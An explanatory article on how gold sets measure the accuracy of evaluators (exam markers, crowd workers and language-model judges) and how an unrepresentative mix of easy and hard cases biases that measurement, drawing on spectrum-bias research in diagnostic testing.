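# Evaluator accuracy on easy and hard cases, and spectrum bias in gold sets

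## Gold sets and how an evaluator's accuracy is measured

A gold set is a collection of cases with known correct answers. Organisations use gold sets to measure evaluators, the people or AI systems that judge whether a piece of work is correct or good. An evaluator might be an examiner who marks biology papers, a paid worker who labels tweets, or a language model that grades another model's answers. The evaluator judges each case without seeing the recorded answer, and the evaluator's accuracy is the share of judgements that match the recorded answers.

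That figure measures accuracy only on the items in the set. The people who rely on it care about the target cases, the cases the evaluator will judge in use, some of which will be hard. Items often get into a gold set because their answers were easy to establish, so there is reason to suspect that accuracy on gold items overstates accuracy on hard target cases.

### Who uses gold sets

Crowd-work platforms divide large labelling jobs among many paid strangers and need to check who is doing the work properly. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the common practice of mixing gold questions with ordinary ones so that workers cannot spot them. Some customers also set a qualification test before the job begins. In its *Test Question Best Practices*, the crowd-work platform Appen recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job. The platform automatically removes workers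 who fall below the customer's accuracy threshold.

Examination boards in England do something similar. In summer 2025, students produced more than 17 million GCSE, AS and A level scripts, and the boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them, according to the regulator, Ofqual. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how the boards monitor marking. Before live marking starts, senior examiners choose some student responses as "seeds" and give each a definitive mark. The marking software then inserts the seeds into an examiner's queue at unannounced intervals, typically at a rate of about 5%. An examiner whose mark falls outside an agreed tolerance may receive guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking.

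The newest users of gold sets are AI developers, many of whom rely on a judge, a language model that acts as an evaluator, to decide how often their own models answer correctly or break a safety policy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) defines a "golden set" for this purpose as prompts, model responses and trusted labels. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, gives a typical example. Two judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, graded the same 3,000 responses. One of the researchers then labelled 504 of them by hand without seeing either verdict: all 252 on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, the DeepSeek judge matched the researcher on 91.4% of verdicts.

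### How a case becomes a gold item

The answer key, or reference answer, is the answer that the organisation records as correct, and it can be wrong. Rhead and colleagues note that when most examiners give a seed a mark other than the definitive one, the definitive mark may be wrong, and that the boards keep no formal record of who set that mark. A key error is any item whose recorded answer is wrong or whose question has no single right answer.

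Agreement also affects which items and labels a gold set contains. According to Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), the senior examiners must all consider the definitive mark the most appropriate one. Builders of other gold sets collect several labels per item and keep only the items on which the annotators agree. This step, called consensus filtering, can discard hard items along with defective ones. On Appen's platform, a running job pauses if too many workers miss and contest the test questions, and the customer then has to review or edit the most controversial ones.

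Some responses are also harder to check than others. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as evaluators on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They chose problems with objective answers so that they could check each response by comparing its final answer with the key. Essays and research plans can't be checked this way.

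Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, make this preference for clear answers an explicit rule. Gold questions need answers that are certain, because if informed people would split evenly on a question, nobody can tell from a worker's answer whether the worker thought about it or guessed. Their procedure uses a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, and selects as gold questions the items whose predicted probabilities are furthest from one half. They also want gold questions to follow the same distribution as the ordinary ones. The two aims conflict, because the most certain items can resemble the rest in format and subject but hardly in certainty.

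Choosing the clearest items as gold questions does little harm when the aim is to catch careless workers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 90 annotators, questions chosen this way separated good annotators from poor ones better than planted instructions such as "Please select the first option". But they are badly suited to measuring a careful worker's accuracy on close calls. As an extreme case from the examination data, Rhead and colleagues point out that seeds on which every examiner agrees might all be blank answers.

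### One hundred verdicts

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers, of which the key records 80 as correct and 20 as wrong.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Evaluator rejects | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The evaluator is right 76 + 10 = 86 times, so its accuracy is 86%, but an evaluator that accepted every answer without reading it would score 80%. Two separate rates are more informative. The error-detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects, here 10/20 = 0.50. The correct-acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, here 76/80 = 0.95.

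Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, here (0.50 + 0.95)/2 = 0.725. Its chance level is 0.5, which is what an evaluator scores by tossing a coin or by accepting every answer (0 on wrong answers, 1 on correct ones). Some papers instead report Youden's J, which gives the same information on a different scale. It is the sum of the two rates minus one, which is 0.45 here and zero at chance.

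Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference between two AI models equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's J. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the evaluator in the table will accept 86% and 81.5% of their answers, so a gap of ten points shrinks to 4.5. They also give a case in which choosing the judge with the higher plain accuracy means choosing the worse judge. On a golden set where 8.3% of responses broke a policy, one judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because harmless responses make up most of the set, but its balanced accuracy is lower, 0.75 to 0.81.

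Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement, handles luck in another way. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that would arise if the evaluator kept its overall proportions of acceptances and rejections but handed them out at random:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

In the table, p<sub>o</sub> is 0.86. The evaluator accepts 86% of answers and the key marks 80% as correct, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.716. Kappa is therefore 0.144/0.284, or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

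Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges, partly because it changes with the proportion of wrong answers in the set. A simple calculation shows this effect. If an evaluator catches 50% of wrong answers and accepts 95% of right ones, its kappa is 0.45 when half the answers are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, kappa drops to 0.37, even though plain accuracy rises to about 93%.

Their other objection is that kappa measures whether two raters agree, not whether they are correct. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 language-model judges with human annotators, whose average pairwise kappa was 0.801. A few of the judges scored slightly higher, so they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. But where the annotators share a mistake, a judge that also makes it gets a higher kappa. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025)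 raise a related concern about SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies gave their judges different instructions and scales but still treated correlation with the human scores as validation.

A single agreement figure also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the two judges matched the human almost equally often, 91.4% and 90.0%. When they disagreed with the human, the DeepSeek judge tended to reject answers the human had accepted, while the Anthropic judge tended to accept answers the human had rejected. Switching from the DeepSeek judge to the Anthropic judge raised the absolute scores of the models under test by four to fifteen points.

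### What counts as "positive"

Most of the literature uses other names for the two rates, and which name goes with which rate depends on what an author calls a positive. In medicine the positive is the disease, so if a wrong answer is treated like a disease, sensitivity is the error-detection rate. Papers on verifiers, which are models that check solutions, usually take the correct answer as the positive. Zhou and colleagues do this, as do Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where sensitivity is therefore the correct-acceptance rate. Collot and colleagues, whose positives are policy violations, follow the medical convention.

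| | If a wrong answer is the positive | If a correct answer is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detection rate | Sensitivity, true positive rate | Specificity, true negative rate |
| Correct-acceptance rate | Specificity, true negative rate | Sensitivity, true positive rate |

Balanced accuracy and J are the same under either convention. Sensitivity and specificity are each the share of items in one true class that the evaluator judged correctly. The share of the evaluator's 14 rejections that were correct (10/14, or 71%) is a different kind of measure, and even reference works confuse the two kinds.

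### Difficulty and ambiguity

Evaluators disagree on some items because the items are hard, and on others because more than one answer is defensible. An item's difficulty is how often competent solvers or evaluators get it wrong even though it has a right answer. An item's ambiguity is how much informed people can reasonably disagree about the answer.

*A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, gives an example of each from biology examinations in England. One student wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts". The vessels constrict, not the blood, so the response did not deserve the mark, but examiners scanning for the keyword awarded it. This is a case of difficulty, because a right mark exists and some competent people missed it. Another student wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects". Some examiners accepted the word as equivalent and others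 did not. One remarked that the response could have earned two marks or four depending on that decision. More care would not resolve the disagreement, because the mark scheme leaves open whether the two terms are equivalent. Many responses mix the two problems. The examiners discussed 64 biology responses, all picked because they had divided markers. Of these, 51 involved uncertainty about what the student meant and 23 involved lapses of attention, so at least ten involved both.

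The distinction affects how to interpret a low score, because an evaluator that departs from the key on a difficult item has made a mistake, while on an ambiguous item it may only have taken the other reasonable view. Gold sets handle ambiguity in different ways. Exam boards allow a tolerance around the definitive mark, and Appen lets a customer accept both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive" as the sentiment of a tweet. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counted every ambiguous case as agreement with its judge and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. Under that rule, the score rises as the human rater calls more cases ambiguous, regardless of what the judge did on them.

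Difficulty also depends on whether the task is to solve a problem or verify an answer. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with prime factorization, where finding the factors of a large number is hard but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. They define a problem's difficulty as the average success rate of 15 models with 64 attempts each. An evaluator can have difficulty for other reasons. The question behind the "vasoconstricts" response may not have been hard for a well-prepared student, but the wording of one wrong answer tripped up the examiners.

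### From gold items to target cases

A set's case mix is its proportions of easy, hard and ambiguous cases. A spectrum effect is a real difference in an evaluator's accuracy between kinds of case. Spectrum bias is the error of reporting accuracy measured on one case mix as accuracy on another. The term comes from medicine. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* applies it to tests studied in a different range of people from those who will take them.

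Some corrections for evaluator error assume that the evaluator is as accurate on new cases as on the gold set, which is the assumption in doubt. Lee and colleagues correct an evaluator's reported pass rate using two rates estimated from human-labelled examples: the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. For the evaluator in the table, the corrected figure is (0.86 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80, which is the true share of correct answers. The correction still works if the proportion of correct answers changes, but their main analysis assumes that the two rates stay the same on the new cases. If the new wrong answers are subtler and the evaluator catches only a quarter of them, it accepts 91% of all answers. The correction, still using 0.50, then gives 91%, although the true share is still 80%.

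The error can also make an evaluator look less accurate than it is. Rhead and colleagues warn that if a board used too many seeds that are difficult to mark, its figures would understate the quality of ordinary marking.

The problem is mildest where software can check the answers. In the examination data that Rhead and colleagues collected, computers marked about 54.5 million multiple-choice and similar items, and the first mark never differed from the final one. Such items need no human evaluator, and the answer key could test one on hard items as readily as on easy ones. No such check exists for an extended essay, so the evaluator's mark is the only one available, and the gold set is the main evidence that it is accurate. But the essays on which experts struggle to settle a mark are the least likely to enter the set. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson (2026) is cautious about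 AI marking for related reasons, arguing that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity and that the evidence has to come from the particular qualification, with its own candidates and types of question.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* reports that its DeepSeek judge matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts overall, but on only about three in five of the responses where its two judges disagreed. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because when two judges give opposite verdicts, exactly one of them can match the human, so they average 50% on such cases however skilled they are. Some of the disputed responses may also have been ambiguous rather than hard. Still, anyone who planned to send that judge only the disputed answers would learn very little from the 91.4%.

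## How the mix of easy and hard cases sets the measured accuracy

An evaluator's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy at each level of difficulty. If w<sub>d</sub> is the share of cases at difficulty level d, and a<sub>d</sub> is the evaluator's accuracy at that level, then overall accuracy A is

A = Σ w<sub>d</sub> a<sub>d</sub>

Suppose an evaluator judges 95% of easy cases correctly and 60% of hard ones. On a gold set that is 90% easy, its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915. If 40% of the target cases are easy, its accuracy on them is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74. Its accuracy at each level of difficulty is the same in both sets, so the 17.5-point drop comes entirely from the change in mix.

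With two difficulty levels, the drop in accuracy is the product of two differences. The share of hard cases is 0.50 higher among the target cases than in the gold set (0.60 − 0.10), and the evaluator's accuracy is 0.35 lower on hard cases than on easy ones (0.95 − 0.60). The drop is therefore 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175.

The formula also applies to the error-detection rate, with weights taken from the wrong answers only, and to the correct-acceptance rate, with weights taken from the correct ones. So a gold set can have the right share of hard cases overall and still give misleading rates. For example, if all its hard items are correct answers that look odd, the measured error-detection rate comes entirely from easy wrong answers.

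### Why accuracy falls with difficulty

Brenner and Gefeller's 1997 model explains why diagnostic tests misclassify some patients more often than others. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a similar model and uses diabetes as one example. A person counts as diabetic if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, but any measurement contains some error. Someone whose true level is 12 will almost never test below 7.0, while someone at 7.1 often will.

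The same reasoning applies to evaluators if the quality of work lies on a scale with a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. The evaluator's impression of each case equals its true quality plus a random error, and the evaluator accepts the case if the impression is above the boundary. The verdict is wrong when the error puts the impression on the wrong side of the boundary. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a correct verdict on a case at distance x from the boundary is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

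| Distance from the boundary, in standard deviations of the evaluator's error | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% |

The 95% and 60% in the example above correspond to distances of about 1.64 and 0.25.

Because the distances are in units of the evaluator's own error, every case is easier for a more skilled evaluator. Halving the error doubles every distance in the table. Accuracy rises by about nine points on a case that moves from 0.25 to 0.5, but by only two on a case that moves from 2 to 4, because it was already close to 100%. Measured accuracy on a gold set of easy cases will therefore rise very little when an evaluator's skill improves.

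In this model accuracy never falls below 50%, but a real evaluator can do worse if its errors tend to go in one direction. If a lenient evaluator's impressions are too favourable by half a standard deviation on average, it will catch only 40% of wrong answers a quarter of a standard deviation below the boundary, while accepting 77% of correct answers a quarter above it. The biology examiners who gave a mark for "vasoconstricts" because they were scanning for the keyword made this kind of error, and more readings of the same sort would not have helped them.

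Both rates depend on how many cases lie near the boundary. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, the underlying values formed a single bell curve with many people near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the values formed two separate humps with few people in between, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. They note that the two-humped pattern can arise when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and healthy controls from the community. A gold set of plainly good and plainly bad work has the same two-humped pattern.

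Usher-Smith and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of the consequences. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, and 10% of patients with the relevant symptoms have the infection. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. On those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. Another study tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50%.

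Shifting the whole bell curve moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. When Usher-Smith and colleagues made the disease rarer by shifting the curve away from the cut-off, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Something similar could happen when developers replace an AI model with a better one and keep the same judge. The new model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones tend to be closer to the boundary, so the judge catches a smaller share of them.

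In the threshold model, an unchanged judge has a lower error-detection rate whenever the wrong answers become subtler. This weakens the case for the common assumption that a judge's two rates stay constant from one set of cases to another. Lee and colleagues' correction for judge error relies on that assumption, which they defend by arguing that developers use the same judge and prompt on both sets.

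### Evaluators who adjust to the mix

The weighting formula treats accuracy at each level as fixed, but an evaluator who expects a different mix may apply a different threshold. Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, analysed 967 x-rays that junior doctors had read in a British emergency department. Radiographers had already put a red dot on the x-rays they considered abnormal, and the doctors knew what the dot meant. Of the x-rays with a dot, 77% were abnormal, compared with 13% of those without.

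The doctors caught 95.8% of the abnormalities on x-rays with a dot and 78.3% on those without. They correctly cleared 56.0% of normal x-rays with a dot and 92.3% of those without. The diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well a reader separates normal from abnormal regardless of the threshold for calling an x-ray abnormal, was nearly the same in both groups, at 37.3 with a dot and 36.1 without. According to Willis, the doctors could tell normal from abnormal equally well in both groups but were readier to call an x-ray abnormal when it had a dot. This is plausible, but the estimate for the dotted group is very imprecise, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of patient.

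A human evaluator who noticed an unusual number of wrong answers in a gold set could react in the same way. A language model that judges each answer in a separate prompt can't detect this unless the prompt indicates it.

### When the gold set has no hard cases

Now suppose the gold set contains only easy cases. It still shows that the evaluator is right on 95% of them, but it contains no information about hard ones. If 60% of the target cases are hard, the evaluator's accuracy across them all could be as low as 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.38 or as high as 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.98.

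*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general result for any population in which some outcomes are missing. The lower bound comes from assuming that every missing outcome is a failure, and the upper bound from assuming that every one is a success. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that the distance between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 0.60, and that a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Ten thousand more easy items would make the estimate of 0.95 very precise, but the range would still be 0.38 to 0.98.

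Only an assumption about the hard cases can narrow the range.

| Assumption about accuracy on hard cases | Accuracy on the target cases |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 to 0.98 |
| No higher than on easy cases | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| At least 50% | 0.68 to 0.98 |
| At least 50%, and no higher than on easy cases | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| The same as on easy cases | 0.95 |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. The assumption in the last row is the strongest, and anyone who quotes the gold-set score as the evaluator's accuracy in use is making it, knowingly or not. Statisticians call it "missing at random", meaning that the reason an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome would have been. Manski considers this rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is particularly doubtful for gold sets, where cases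 may be missing because experts could not settle on an answer. A floor of 50% is easier to defend, but the lenient evaluator described above would fall below it on subtle wrong answers.

Bounds this wide have never been popular. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and Manski recounts that Cochran later downplayed the idea because the resulting margins were too large to be useful. But a wide range is still more informative than reporting only 0.95. The range in the example is, if anything, too narrow, because it assumes that exactly 60% of the target cases are hard, and in practice that share has to be estimated too.

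A gold set with even a few hard cases is better than one with none, because the remaining problem is sample size, which more data can solve, though it may take a lot more. If ten items in a set of 100 are hard and the evaluator gets six of them right, the standard error on that 60% is about 15 percentage points. Reweighting the results to match the mix of target cases would then make more than half of the estimate depend on those ten items.

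### When a gold set overstates accuracy, and when it doesn't

A gold set overstates accuracy if it has too few hard cases and the evaluator does worse on them. If only one of these conditions holds, the bias disappears or the set understates accuracy. A set with too many hard cases also overstates accuracy if the evaluator does better on them.

| | Too few hard cases in the gold set | Same mix as the target cases | Too many hard cases in the gold set |
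|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls with difficulty | Overstates | Unbiased | Understates |
| Accuracy is the same at every level | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Accuracy rises with difficulty | Understates | Unbiased | Overstates |

The table is based on a correct answer key, since errors in the key also distort the score. The pattern in the bottom row is probably uncommon, although an examiner who skims routine answers and studies the awkward ones might show it.

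An evaluator's accuracy can be similar on easy and hard cases because it is very good or because it is very bad. Suppose easy cases lie two units from the boundary and hard cases a quarter of a unit. An evaluator whose error has a standard deviation of one unit scores 97.7% on easy cases and 59.9% on hard ones, a gap of 38 points. With a standard deviation of a tenth of a unit, the scores are 100% and 99.4%. With ten units, they are 58% and 51%, because the evaluator is close to guessing on every case. The mix of cases matters most for evaluators between these extremes, which judge easy cases well but struggle with hard ones.

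The effects of a mismatch can also cancel out in the average. If the target cases have subtler wrong answers than the gold set but more obvious correct ones, the error-detection rate might fall by ten points while the correct-acceptance rate rises by ten. Balanced accuracy would then be the same on both sets, although the evaluator would accept a larger share of the wrong answers in the target cases.

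A gold set can have too many hard cases, particularly if researchers build it to be challenging. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges decide whether a response meets a single written requirement. The researchers had four language models assess many requirements and discarded every one on which all four agreed. The models then reassessed the disputed requirements one at a time. If all four now agreed, the item went into an "easy" subset of 2,034 items. If they still disagreed, two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments, and if those two agreed, the item went into a "hard" subset of 1,452.

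GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy subset and 56.0% on the hard one. The four models had disagreed once even on the easy items, so a score on this set probably understates how well a judge does on ordinary requirements. But Pan and colleagues also discarded the items on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed, which may have been the hardest or the most ambiguous, so the set isn't simply tilted towards difficulty.

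### Why rankings can reverse

People often use a gold set to choose between evaluators rather than to estimate how accurate one of them is. The mix of easy and hard cases can affect this choice even though all the candidates are tested on the same items. If one evaluator is better on easy cases and another is better on hard ones, the mix determines which one scores higher.

The evaluator from the earlier example, here called the novice, is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. A careless expert tosses a coin on one case in five, and on the rest is right on practically every easy case and 81% of hard ones. The expert's overall accuracy is therefore 90% on easy cases and 75% on hard ones. On the gold set, where 90% of cases are easy, the novice is more accurate, with 91.5% against the expert's 88.5%. On the target cases, 60% of which are hard, the expert is more accurate, with 81%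 against the novice's 74%. The two are equally accurate when a quarter of the cases are hard.

Differences in random error alone cannot produce this result, because in the threshold model the evaluator with the smaller error is more accurate at every distance from the boundary. A reversal can occur only if the evaluators also differ in another way, such as carelessness, leniency or knowledge of particular subjects.

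RubricEval contains a reversal of this kind. Qwen3-235B scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini on the easy subset (89.9% to 87.2%) but lower on the hard subset (63.9% to 70.2%). If hard items made up the same share of met and unmet requirements, the two judges would tie on a set that was about 30% hard. The size of the reversal is uncertain because o3 helped set the answers for the hard subset, and o3-mini may share some of its mistakes. Pan and colleagues had people label a sample of 160 items from across the benchmark, and the human labels matched the recorded answers on 85% of them, so some recorded answers may be mistakes that o3-mini shares.

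Judges' ranks show larger changes between benchmarks, but difficulty is only one possible cause. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ranked 21 judges by kappa on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two responses human experts preferred, whereas JudgeBench records which is objectively correct, so the two test partly different skills. The judges' scores on MT-Bench were also close together, with an average gap of 0.6 points of kappa between adjacent ranks, so a small change in kappa could move a judge several places. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks, as a judge that is strong on every kind of case would be expected to.

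Research on benchmarks for AI models, rather than for judges, gives some reason to expect rankings to be more stable than scores when the mix of tasks changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) relates an agent's score on a subset of tasks to its score on the full benchmark through a change of scale, a shift up or down, and a residual that differs from agent to agent. The scale and shift are the same for every agent, so only the residuals can change the ranking. Tasks that nearly every agent fails, or that nearly every agent passes, contribute little to the ranking and can be left out with little harm.

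That is reassuring about hard cases that every evaluator gets wrong, but not about hard cases that experts handle better than novices. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions from the same pool under four sampling schemes, two of which copied the mix of existing benchmarks. Changing the mix moved the models' scores and sometimes reversed the order of two models or changed which model ranked first, even when the overall ranking stayed much the same. These reversals matter to a buyer choosing between two models with close scores.

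A gold set with no hard cases can't show whether the novice or the expert is more accurate on the target cases. The novice scores 95% on the easy items and the expert 90%. Without further assumptions, the novice's accuracy on the target cases could be anywhere from 38% to 98%, and the expert's from 36% to 96%.

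## What diagnostic test research found about unrepresentative patients

Medical researchers encountered this problem decades before AI developers did. They evaluate a new diagnostic test by trying it on people whose disease status they already know, much as an organisation tries an evaluator on a gold set. By the 1970s, doctors had adopted many tests that looked promising but later proved worthless. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why.

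Researchers identified two faults in studies of diagnostic tests, either of which could make a test look better than it was. Some studies included too narrow a range of people with the disease, or of people without it. In others, the diagnosis was not independent of the test. If the person making the diagnosis has seen the test result, or the person reading the test knows the diagnosis, the result and the diagnosis will agree more often than they should.

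Ransohoff and Feinstein illustrated the faults with two tests. One measures carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some tumours release into the blood. The other, the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, checks for bacterial infection using a dye that active white blood cells turn blue. They argued that avoiding the faults might have prevented both the early optimism about these tests and the later disillusionment.

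### What went wrong with the CEA test

CEA looks like a better test for bowel cancer when the people without cancer are healthy than when they have other bowel diseases. In one early series, only one of 43 healthy people tested positive, a specificity of 98%. But 70% of patients with transmural colitis or ileitis (inflammations of the bowel) tested positive, as did a third of those with diverticulitis. Doctors need a test that can tell such patients from people with cancer. If the colitis and ileitis patients had been the only controls, the specificity would have been 30%.

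The CEA test's sensitivity is low for early colon cancer and rises with the stage of the disease, according to CancerNetwork. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested blood samples from 956 elderly people in the Australian town of Busselton and checked four years of health records. Six of the 44 people who tested positive died of cancers associated with CEA, while 18 of the 912 who tested negative developed such cancers. The test had flagged only 6 of these 24 people, or 25%, although some of the cancers may have begun after the blood sample. Specificity was about 96%, presumably because few of the townspeople had inflamed bowels.

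*CEA (Carcinoembryonic Antigen)* reports that an expert panel found the test could not distinguish localised cancers from benign disorders and advised against using it to screen people without symptoms. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* later reported a pooled sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 86% for colorectal cancer. Even these figures may be too high, since 40% of the review's 151 studies had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

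The same fault is still common in research on CEA. *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer* reviews studies of a stool version of the test, all of which recruited patients who already had a diagnosis rather than people attending for screening. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer* lists spectrum bias as a possible weakness of its results, because some of the studies it pooled used healthy controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease.

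### Comparing the sickest with the healthiest

Much of the problem comes from case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with the disease and people without it separately. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that these studies often compare the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". In a cross-sectional study, everyone enters for the same reason, such as shortness of breath, and the researchers then establish who has the disease.

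Sensitivity depends only on the people with the disease, so it comes out too high if they are all severely ill. Specificity depends only on the people without it, so it comes out too high if they are all in excellent health. Similarly, blatantly wrong answers in a gold set would inflate the error-detection rate, and plainly correct answers would inflate the correct-acceptance rate.

A few difficult cases among the patients without a disease can noticeably lower a test's measured specificity. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a blood marker for heart failure, in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart condition but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their BNP levels averaged 346 pg/mL, compared with 110 for the other 770. The test's specificity was 76%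 with these 72 patients included and would have been about 82% without them, so excluding less than 9% of the patients without acute heart failure would have reduced the measured false-positive rate by about a quarter.

Researchers can also narrow the range of cases by discarding unclear test results. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with 146 patients between them, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study, of 183 patients, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. It enrolled consecutive patients and made the operator call every scan positive or negative, while the first two used convenience samples. Kohn and colleagues suggest that the first two may have had better results because they left out ambiguous scans, but can't confirm that this happened.

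The case-control design causes another problem even if the patients are typical. Because the researchers decide how many people with and without the disease to recruit, the study can't show how likely someone with a positive result is to have it. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a study of spinal epidural abscess, a rare infection near the spinal cord, with 63 patients and 126 controls. Five of the patients and one control had the three classic symptoms, and the researchers reported that the symptoms meant an 83% chance of an abscess. That figure holds only if a third of all such patients have one. If only 1% did, the same data would give a chance of about 9%. Similarly, if half the answers in a gold set are wrong, the share of an evaluator's rejections that are correct on that set is a poor guide to the share in ordinary use.

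The design remains popular because it is convenient. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that developers of medical AI typically use it for a first validation, partly because it makes a reference standard easier to establish. But it divides people cleanly into sick and healthy, and leaves out those with conditions that mimic the disease in ordinary practice.

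### One dipstick, two kinds of patient

Comparing studies can't isolate the effect of the patients, because the studies differ in other ways too. Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, avoided this problem by using one dipstick test for urinary tract infection on 366 consecutive patients at the same emergency department and walk-in clinic. The doctors first recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory technicians who didn't know these estimates then ran the dipstick test and cultured each sample to establish who was infected.

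The dipstick detected 92% of infections in the 107 patients whose estimated probability of infection was above 50%, many of whom had the characteristic symptoms, and 56% in the other 259. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, since the lower bound for the first group is 82% and the upper bound for the second is 79%. A study that recruited only patients with typical symptoms would have reported the 92% figure, and a doctor who relied on it to rule out infection in less typical patients would have missed 44% of their infections.

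The 36-point gap is about as large as the novice evaluator's gap between easy and hard cases. But it comes from a single test, which Lachs and colleagues chose because they suspected a problem.

### How large the inflation usually is

Striking examples are a poor guide to the typical effect, so several teams have analysed large collections of test studies to see which designs go with higher reported accuracy. Their usual measure is the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it:

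DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

If both rates are 80%, the DOR is 4 × 4 = 16. A test that does no better than chance has a DOR of 1.

Pavlou and colleagues report that Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs inflated the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) about threefold (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). According to Catalog of Bias, a later review of 31 meta-analyses found that studies comparing severe cases with healthy controls had DORs 4.9 times as high as cohort studies did, while other case-control designs gave estimates similar to those of cohort studies. This suggests that most of the inflation comes from using extreme patients rather than from recruiting cases and controls separately.

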